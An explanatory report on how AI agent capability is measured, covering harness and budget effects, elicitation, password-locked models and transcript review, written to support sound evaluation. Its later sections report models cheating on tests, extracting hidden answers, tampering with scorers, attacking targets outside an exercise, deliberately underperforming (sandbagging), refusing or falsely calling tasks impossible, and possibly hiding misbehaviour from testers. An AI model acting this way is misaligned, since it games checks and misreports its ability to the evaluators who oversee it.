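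The harnesses differ in what carries over from one request to the next. A game takes many moves, which the model makes over a long series of requests. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model chooses to keep carry over. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of repeating it.

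Memory made more difference than extra reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a news analysis, reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games it solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. Because the adapter combined preserved reasoning with compaction, these scores don't show how much each contributed.

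The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same simple memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in that harness, so Astra's 62.7% was a large improvement. Many news stories, including TNW's own launch coverage, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effects of a better model and a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, reports that the same two features tripled Sol's score. Three times 7.8% is about 23%, still far below the 62.7% Astra scored without them.

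The adapter score instead measures how well Astra plays when it runs in software designed for it. This is closer to the performance a customer could get by building on OpenAI's service with those features turned on. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure to present the benchmark as solved.

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral. It gives every model the same memory, but it may disadvantage some models more than others. If one company trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and another trains its to keep good notes, discarding the reasoning will hurt the first company's models more. Giving each model its maker's preferred harness would avoid this, but the test would then compare whole products, and a high score might reflect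 a company's engineering more than its model.

A buyer choosing between products should use that second comparison, with the same spending limit for each product. A researcher tracking models over time should keep the harness fixed. An evaluator assessing hazard should use the best harness an attacker could plausibly obtain, since attackers have no reason to use a weaker one.

### Drawing the curve

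Since no single budget suits every purpose, an evaluator can report how the score changes with spending. She can draw the curve from one set of long attempts:

1. Choose a limit well above what most attempts should need, and run several attempts at each task.
2. Record the running total of tokens at every submission, along with whether it was correct.
3. For each smaller budget, count the share of attempts that had succeeded by then.
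4. Convert tokens into money, and plot the success rate against the cost on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of cost takes up the same width.
5. Compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. If it is still rising by more than the error bars can explain, report the final score as a lower bound.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran five separate sessions for each agent on each task. Each session had a target of 100 million tokens, and if the agent stopped before reaching it, the researchers resumed the same session. This extended the curves of agents that stop too soon, but a user who doesn't restart such an agent would get less capability than its curve shows.

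The method assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its token limit. An agent that can see how many tokens remain may hurry when few are left, so the evaluator should check a few points on the curve by running attempts with those smaller limits.

Step 4 matters because tokens are a poor measure of cost. In Ye and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per attempt as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much ($0.07 against $0.63). The price of a token also depends on whether the provider has stored the text from an earlier request. Stored text is usually much cheaper than new text, and an agent rereads its own history at every step.

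### Choosing a point on the curve

AISI and the security company Irregular suggest looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once. It solves 20 tasks after spending $4 on each, 20 after spending $15 on each and ten after spending $60 on each, and it never solves the other 50.

| Limit per task | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
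|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0 | $300 | none solved |
| $5 | 20 | $480 | $24.00 |
| $20 | 40 | $1,580 | $39.50 |
| $80 | 50 | $4,980 | $99.60 |

With a $5 limit, for example, the 20 solved tasks cost $80 in total and the 80 unsolved tasks cost $5 each. The cost per success is lowest at a limit between the extremes, because a very low limit wastes money on attempts that stop too early and a high limit wastes it on attempts that were never going to succeed.

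AISI suggests using this low point to set an evaluation's budget. That works well for someone who wants each success to cost as little as possible, but it would be a mistake in many hazard tests. In this example, an agent limited to that budget fails 30 of the 50 tasks it can solve with more tokens, and an attacker may want one of those 30 badly enough to pay for it.

A firm should choose its limit according to what a solved task is worth. Raising the limit from $5 to $20 costs $1,100 and solves 20 more tasks, or $55 each. Raising it from $20 to $80 costs $3,400 and solves ten more, or $340 each. If a solved task is worth $100, the firm should stop at $20, even though the average cost per success is higher than at $5. This assumes that the firm can recognise a success and that failed attempts do no damage.

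A different method can also shift the whole curve. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents a sorting job with 2.6 million items, each pairing a shopper's search with a product. Having Claude Opus 5 judge every item separately would have cost an estimated $17,273. When Opus 5 was allowed to build its own cheaper tool, it kept about 82% of its score for $26. A buyer who looked only at the first method would conclude that the work was unaffordable. But across all models and jobs, 48 of 60 runs using the cheaper method scored clearly below what the same model achieved by judging items one at a time.

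For a hazard test, the evaluator starts with what an attacker could spend, which is often more than the test's default budget implies. AISI's cybersecurity attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A lone hobbyist could afford that, so the results are relevant to amateurs as well as governments. As prices fall, amateurs will be able to afford larger budgets too.

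A government could spend far more per attempt than AISI did. If the curve is still rising at the evaluator's limit, she doesn't know what such an attacker could achieve. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. She can use this trend to make a starting estimate for somewhat larger budgets, but it can't continue indefinitely because no success rate can exceed 100%. She can't tell from the rising part of the curve where it will level off.

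## Drawing out capability with prompts, tools and fine-tuning

An agent that could repair a company's database might keep stopping to ask for permission because it hasn't been told that nobody will answer. Adding one sentence to the prompt to tell it so may raise its score more than a tenfold increase in its token budget would. Elicitation is largely a search for improvements like this one. Evaluators can miss large gains or report gains that don't exist.

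### Running an elicitation experiment

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* and an example protocol from METR (2024) cover much the same ground. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's best-practice document, still refers evaluators of agents to METR's version. Together, the UK AISI and METR protocols suggest the following procedure.

1. Divide the tasks into a development set, for trying out ideas, and a held-out set. METR suggests using the public part of its task suite for development and the private part for the final test. Tasks from the same family should stay together, or a trick that works on one will flatter the score on its siblings.
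2. Record a baseline with a plain prompt and a simple harness, and decide which comparison the experiment will make.
3. Run a small pilot. It shows whether the tools work and how much the scores vary, which determines how many tasks the evaluator needs.
4. Read the failed attempts and work out why each one failed. An AISI team did this systematically with 6,390 transcripts in UK AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and its findings included refusals and misused tools.
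5. Make changes and measure them on the development set, starting with the most glaring failures. The changes might be a prompt that tells the model to break the task into parts, a Python interpreter, several copies of the model that criticise each other's work, or fine-tuning.
6. Stop when another team could no longer make quick and predictable improvements. This is METR's criterion, and it is a matter of judgement.
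7. Freeze everything and run the held-out tasks.

When an evaluation is meant to show that a model falls below a danger threshold, METR's protocol asks for a 95% interval entirely below that threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks, with a statistical correction for deciding when to stop, or treats the model as above the threshold. METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars.

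### What happens without held-out tasks

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks. Unknown to her, the prompts are equally good, and the agent solves each task half the time with any of them. The 20 scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest will be on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will score about 59% on these tasks but average 50% on new ones.

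| Prompts tried | Expected best score, 100 tasks | Expected best score, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.9% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% |

She would find the same inflation on a development set, so only the held-out score counts as the result. AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which stops colleagues from repeating failed ideas and lets readers see how many attempts it took to find the successful one.

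Luck can inflate a score, and so can a hint fitted to the test tasks. After reading the failures, the evaluator may add a hint that the password is often in the backup folder. If that is true of her test tasks, the score really will rise, but the hint won't help with a network that someone else set up.

In a hazard test, an inflated score overstates the danger, which is safer than understating it. It can still do harm if the evaluator concludes from it that she has found a good prompt and can stop looking.

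If the held-out run reveals a broken tool, which it may, she can repair the tool and run everything again. But if she rewrites the prompt to address the failures she read in that run, the held-out set has become a second development set and she needs new tasks.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on a maths benchmark and ten points on a coding benchmark may be very different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

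1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computing power C.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the improvement, such as a new tool or a better prompt.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

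AISI says research has found that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The survey by Davidson and colleagues gives those two figures as minimums. It found that most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one, with individual estimates ranging from about 5 to more than 3,900 times.

The estimates vary so widely partly because the unit depends on how much extra training compute raises scores on a given benchmark. Suppose a new prompt adds ten points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the prompt is equivalent to using about 3 times as much compute (10^0.5). If a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the prompt is equivalent to using 100 times as much. This probably explains the largest estimate, which was for training a model to follow instructions, a skill that ordinary pre-training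 on text prediction does little to improve.

The estimates have other weaknesses, most of which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments of their own, and they often had to settle for a lower bound because the published results included no model of the right size. The techniques tend to help with a narrow range of tasks, while more training helps with almost everything. Some also make the model much more expensive to run. Having a verifier choose among 100 candidate solutions, for example, multiplied the cost by about 200. Nobody knew how far the gains would add up when techniques were combined, or whether they would hold for larger models.

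The figures are also from 2023. One of the techniques was asking a model to think step by step, which many current models do unprompted, so asking may no longer improve their scores. The survey is good evidence that cheap changes can make a large difference, but evaluators can't use its multiples to correct a new model's score.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

An evaluator who has tried 20 prompts and some fine-tuning doesn't know how much she has missed, because she doesn't know the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got round this by hiding an ability on purpose:

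1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do a task well.
2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model to attempt the same task, and collected its answers.
3. They trained a copy of the capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak model when it didn't.
4. They tried to recover the good answers without using the password, and compared the result with the performance that the password unlocked.

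Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution contains much more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

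Fine-tuning on one group of subjects also usually restored performance on others, even when each had its own password. It restored much less when the fine-tuning tasks came from an area that had never been locked.

Poor demonstrations were a more serious problem. Locked models given examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed well short of their real ability, however many examples they saw. Developers have had to use such examples. In its tests of Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their own result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from those tests.

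If an evaluator can't write a good answer but can recognise one, she can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The training recovered most of the hidden performance in coding, where the model's locked answers were sometimes right. It did worse in maths, where the weak model being imitated hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. A model locked into producing random text didn't recover at all.

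These models were probably easier to unlock than a naturally hidden ability would be, because the researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into them and a brief round of training may leave only a shallow lock. In a separate experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. The study also isn't a fair test of prompting, because the researchers did not try to harden the models against clever prompts.

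In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder challenge. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and another team had to identify those two. Prompting didn't reliably bring out their hidden performance, but fine-tuning each on one correct solution to a task from the test in question did. The table shows how much some of the scores rose after this training. The tests are GPQA (science questions), InterCode CTF (hacking exercises), BBH (reasoning puzzles), BigCodeBench (programming) and noughts and crosses.

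| Model | Demonstration from | Tested on | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, locked on many tests | GPQA | InterCode CTF | 17 |
| Cedar | GPQA | Noughts and crosses | 41 |
| Oak, locked only on InterCode CTF | InterCode CTF | InterCode CTF | about 35 |
| Oak | BBH | InterCode CTF | 0 |
| Baobab, not locked | GPQA | GPQA | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not locked | BigCodeBench | BBH | 10 |

Oak shows how evaluators can miss a locked capability. Its lock covered a single test, and training on other tests did not remove it. The team hadn't had time to set up training on tool-using tasks such as InterCode CTF, so it classified Oak as normal.

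The size of a gain was also a poor guide to how much capability the lock had hidden. The password raised Oak's score on InterCode CTF by only 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35, and two models with no hidden capability gained 10. Some of these gains must be ordinary improvement at the task. Some may be luck, because Taylor and colleagues describe keeping whichever stage of fine-tuning scored highest on the test itself, which inflates a score just as choosing the best of 20 prompts does.

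### When fine-tuning supports an upper bound

Experiments with password-locked models show that fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability. To use fine-tuning to put an upper bound on a model's capability, an evaluator has to argue that it would have recovered a hidden ability in the model she is testing. In the Redwood Research post on elicitation, Clymer breaks this argument into parts that can fail separately.

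The training tasks have to resemble the test tasks closely enough that whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back in training. When there are few tasks, dividing them at random doesn't guarantee this. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks split into two groups of five, with a task about secretly colluding with other models in the test group. If the model deliberately does badly only on collusion, training it on the other group may not change that, as happened with Oak.

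If the fine-tuning tasks are made more like the test tasks, training may teach the model to do something it couldn't do before. In a hazard test, the resulting overestimate is less serious than an underestimate. But a developer who trains a model on the exact dangerous task may learn only that almost any model can be taught it.

The training also has to reward the model's best performance. Training on demonstrations doesn't do this if the demonstrator is worse than the model or works in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might lose a useful habit. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it works only if the model sometimes produces better work on its own and the grader scores that work higher.

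This problem is still manageable for most tasks, because a person can spend a week preparing an example of something an agent does in five minutes. Training without human answers may also help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its method matched or exceeded human supervision on a range of tasks. But as models become more capable than the people who grade them, evaluators will find it harder to know whether they are rewarding the best answer or only the most convincing one.

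Finally, the training has to work with the examples available. A habit that shows up on one task in a thousand barely affects the average training score, so fine-tuning may not remove it, and that task could be the dangerous one. Fine-tuning may also be unable to draw out some abilities. Clymer gives the example of a future model that gets better at a job over a month of doing it, when developers can only train it on much shorter stretches of work. A capable model might also interfere with its own training, although Clymer is more worried about the more ordinary failures.

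Developers can test their elicitation method on models that have been locked in several different ways, each trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The method should unlock all of them without the password. Developers judge the result against the model's score with the password, so the test can only use abilities that someone has already brought out. It can't show that the method would find an ability nobody has seen.

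For question-and-answer tests with good demonstrations, the evidence for fine-tuning is strong enough that an evaluator who skips it should have a reason. The evidence is much weaker for long agent tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues worked with models of about 7 billion parameters on short problems, and Taylor and colleagues studied two locked models built from one older model, Llama 3.3 70B. Without good demonstrations, a low score after fine-tuning is better treated as evidence about the methods tried than as an upper limit on the model's capability.

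### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task well. For example, a prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested.

This line is harder to draw for fine-tuning, and the type of training doesn't settle it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced itself. Reinforcement learning, however, may only make existing behaviour more frequent, as the pass@k comparisons by Yue and colleagues suggested.

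Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, suggest measuring how much information the model has to take from its training examples. Just before the model trains on example i for the first time, the evaluator records its loss ℓᵢ. This is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits. When training is over, she measures the average loss L on new examples. The excess description length is

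EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits after 100 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 after a single example and stays there, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, so its EDL is about 90 bits. The two models have matching scores both before and after training, but the second learned 50 times as much information from the examples, so the first probably had the ability already.

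A couple of bits can be enough because the model may only need to learn what the evaluator wants. Reasonable answers to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4" and "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer to give. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from one example were often enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability, and that elicitation and teaching left different patterns in the EDL. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result from training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which produced up to half of the performance gain available from fine-tuning. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, which leaves little room for a new skill.

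EDL doesn't provide a sharp boundary. It depends on the training method as well as the model, so comparisons are fair only when the method stays the same. It can also conflate format with substance. If a model gives correct answers in the wrong form, its loss will fall quickly as it learns the form. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

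A simpler check is to give the same training to a model that the evaluator is confident lacks the ability. If that model gains just as much, the examples are probably teaching the ability. Another simple check is to see whether the demonstration contains the solution to the test. In the experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training on one game of noughts and crosses raised most models to nearly 100%. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the game it had seen.

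For a hazard assessment, the distinction between drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one matters mainly because teaching takes more data and expertise. Someone with a handful of examples and a small budget can draw out an ability the model already has. An attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't care which of the two he has done. But if he can only send it prompts, he is limited to the abilities that prompts can reach, and a score obtained by fine-tuning may overstate what he could get.

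### How much effort is enough?

Someone can always object that a better prompt would have raised a model's score. The objection is reasonable because large gains are sometimes found after the first tests. OpenAI, for example, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings.

The best reply is to match the effort to a particular actor, as Clymer does with his red team of contractors. AISI suggests considering how well different attackers could apply elicitation techniques, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they have. To make the match visible, an evaluator can save a copy of her prompts and harness at intervals and run all the copies on the held-out tasks at the end. In a hypothetical case, the results might be:

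| Hours of work | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 40 | 46% |
| 160 | 49% |

These figures support the claim that an attacker with similar skills and a week to spend would get roughly 46%. The flattening also suggests that more of the same work won't achieve much, though a technique the team never thought of might still achieve more.

An evaluator's means of drawing out capability seldom match an attacker's exactly, and either may have the advantage. The evaluator has a development set with known answers, which an attacker usually lacks. But the attacker may know the target better, and can wait for someone to publish a better method.

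METR's criterion, whether another team could quickly and predictably do better, is deliberately modest because no team can foresee every improvement. METR therefore recommends adjusting the score for the elicitation work that others might do over the following months. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with precautions starting at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

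A buffer is easy to apply while models are weak. In 2024 METR judged that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if its developer scaled it up fourfold. The leading models have since far exceeded that limit, so evaluators can no longer rely on a wide margin to cover capability they failed to draw out, and have to estimate how much a specified attacker could add.

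## Checking the runs for refusals, cheating and awareness of the test

A test with sound tasks and a generous budget still gives a wrong score if the runs don't measure what the evaluator intended. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes an example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. One of HAL's tests is the airline part of τ-bench, whose grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose harness often ended conversations in other ways, so the grader checked only 51% of its runs, and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the unchecked runs on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, closing the 13-point gap between this harness and one written specifically for the benchmark.

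Most of the gain came from tasks in which the agent only had to look something up. The benchmark counts such a task as passed whenever the database ends up unchanged. An agent that did nothing would also pass, so the gain on these tasks is weak evidence of skill. On tasks that required changing the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The corrected comparison is still fairer, because the same lenient rule had already applied to 98% of the other harness's runs.

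Nothing about the original 30% looked wrong. Liu also rescored four saved files from a related benchmark with its newer grading software, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software had rebuilt the tasks without some of the tools, yet it still printed a score. One easy precaution is to publish the share of runs that the grader checked.

### Errors in both directions

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts, which record what an agent was told, wrote and did. They combined their findings with reports from other testers. The table gives some of the causes they list.

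| Effect on the score | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Refusal | An agent declines the task, or stops working on it without explanation |
| Too low | Missing or broken tools | Tool errors accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests |
| Too low | Grading error | A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one set of tasks by 16% |
| Too low | Deliberate underperformance | A model reasons that it should answer wrongly on purpose |
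| Too high | Leaked answers | Agents found solutions to hacking exercises in online blogs |
| Too high | Shortcuts | Agents copied a bug fix from later versions of the code |
| Too high | Tampering with the scorer | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success |

These errors can be large. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the same airline benchmark, starting with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which the stronger agents did worse. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. Leaving those out raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

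Since exactly half the tasks were removed, these figures imply an average pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty ones. The faulty tasks had been lowering every agent's score by almost as much as they could. But the new average doesn't show how agents would do on repaired versions of those tasks. The search also began with failures, so it was less likely to find tasks that agents passed when they shouldn't have.

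### Three time horizons for one model

In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

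| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats twice.

- Counting the cheating runs as failures gives 3/8, or 37.5%. This assumes that the model would have failed both times if it had kept to the rules.
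- Discarding them gives 3/6, or 50%. This assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did in its honest attempts.
- Counting them as successes gives 5/8, or 62.5%. This assumes either that it would have succeeded honestly both times, or that exploiting the test is part of the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

The first rule gives a cautious estimate of honest performance, but only if reviewers caught all the cheating. The second is unbiased if cheating is unrelated to how an honest attempt would have gone. That is doubtful, because a model may well cheat mostly when it is stuck, and the remaining honest runs would then overstate its ability. If the model cheats on every attempt at a task, discarding those runs also removes the task. This happened to several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

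Under the third rule, Sol's result is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR doesn't trust its tasks. The rule also counts work the model didn't do. An employer who wants a program can't use one that only passes a hidden test. But a model that breaks into the test environment has shown a skill that matters when assessing hacking ability, and recording only a failure would lose that information.

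METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even comparisons with other models depend on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest figure is more than 20 times longer. METR did conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, which are weaker evidence than a successful test of its own would have been.

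METR also thinks that the prompt and task wording affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this with results from simulated hacking exercises that UK AISI ran. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An evaluator who finds a lot of cheating can therefore clarify the rules and rerun the tasks, instead of guessing how the model would have done without cheating.

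Cheating may become less of a problem as models improve. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some very hard hacking tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result covers only one kind of opportunity to cheat. METR warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

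### Reading the transcripts

Reviewers can't read every transcript of a large evaluation, so they have to choose which to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading some passes and some failures, then looking for oddities. An agent that succeeds in very few steps may have taken a shortcut. An agent may have a broken tool if it solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, or if it keeps receiving "command not found".

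Their worked example began with surprisingly low scores on Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks. Reading some of the failures showed that agents were declining to take important steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of these cases, because models refuse in varied language. The researchers therefore wrote definitions for four codes and had a language model apply them to whole transcripts:

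1. No refusal. The agent makes an earnest attempt.
2. Partial refusal. It objects at some point but makes meaningful progress.
3. Indirect refusal. It avoids the task without saying so.
4. Critical refusal. It refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

When they checked the results, they found agents that had given up and claimed the task was impossible, and they added this behaviour to the third code. The decision matters because an agent that wrongly believes a task is impossible may be showing a real limit on its ability, so an evaluator who reruns or discards all "refusals" could remove a genuine failure.

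The automated reviewer agreed with the human labels on 99% of transcripts. That is encouraging, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the researcher supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues say they followed earlier work in labelling a quarter of their data, but the 400 samples they report are about 32% of the 1,247 transcripts they describe. They list how many samples to label as an open question.

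How many runs an evaluator should read depends partly on how much an error could change the score. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 randomly chosen passing runs and finds no cheating. The 95% upper bound on the cheating rate is then about 3% of passing runs, so if the score is 50%, undetected cheating probably accounts for no more than 1.5 points. That may be good enough for an average over 500 tasks, but not for METR's time horizon, because a few false successes on the five longest tasks could change the result. If the model attempts each of those tasks eight times, the evaluator should read all 40 runs.

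An automated reviewer can narrow the search when the behaviour is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the reviewer flags 90% of the cheating runs and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 cheating runs and 49 honest ones. Only about a quarter of the flags are correct, but a person has 67 transcripts to read instead of 1,000. She should also read a sample of the unflagged runs, since the reviewer's output doesn't reveal the two cheating runs it missed.

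The transcripts can be wrong. In HAL's airline archive, Liu found the grader's actions listed as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 records. The grader replays the correct solution to work out what the database should contain, and the software had saved those steps to the agent's list of actions. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete correct solution. HAL has since added a warning, but the archived records are unchanged.

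### Knowing that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The simplest measure is how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, instead ask the model directly. They show it 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and ask up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. They then calculate the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5, and the 12 models they tested reached between 0.76 and 0.89.

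The choice of questions and the choice of model to write the "real use" transcripts can both distort this measurement. Questions that work well for one model may work badly for another, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues choose the best set for each. Every judge in their experiment found the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, so a model can appear to recognise tests when it is partly recognising a style of writing. Even a careful measurement shows only how well a model can recognise a test when asked, and the model may not consider the question during an ordinary test.

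Measures of test awareness can also disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports Anthropic's finding that this model more often mentioned being tested than recent predecessors did, while a second measure pointed the other way.

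Stated awareness of being tested has become common in some tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. A year later, OpenAI found stated awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs in a simulation of ordinary coding work, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's own tests of Astra, which tempt a model to deceive or sabotage, the rate was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Much of the gap between 9.6% and 50.6% is probably due to how artificial the situations were.

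All of these rates come from tests of behaviour, and a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched may behave differently when it thinks it isn't. Apollo Research therefore says that its low rates of misbehaviour for Astra are not substantial evidence either way.

Awareness of the test affects capability scores less. Knowing that a maths problem belongs to a benchmark doesn't help a model solve it, so a model that solves it without cheating has still demonstrated the ability. Awareness can distort the score if it leads the model to cheat or deliberately underperform, but the rates above don't show how often that happens.

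To test whether noticing a test changes a model's score, evaluators could give it the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the scores. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't wouldn't settle the question, because difficulty may cause a model both to mention the test and to fail. On OpenAI's hardest hacking tasks, much of Astra's reasoning about the test was about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

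### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators have seen models underperform on purpose, mostly in situations designed to tempt them to. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In another, it considered underperforming and then answered honestly. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. These cases show that models can underperform on purpose without being directly told to, but not that this has lowered any published benchmark score.

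Detecting deliberate underperformance from the answers alone is difficult. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a check that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 12 or lower would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 tests, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The check missed small models told to do badly because their scores didn't fall far enough below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that methods based on accuracy also failed in a 2025 auditing game.

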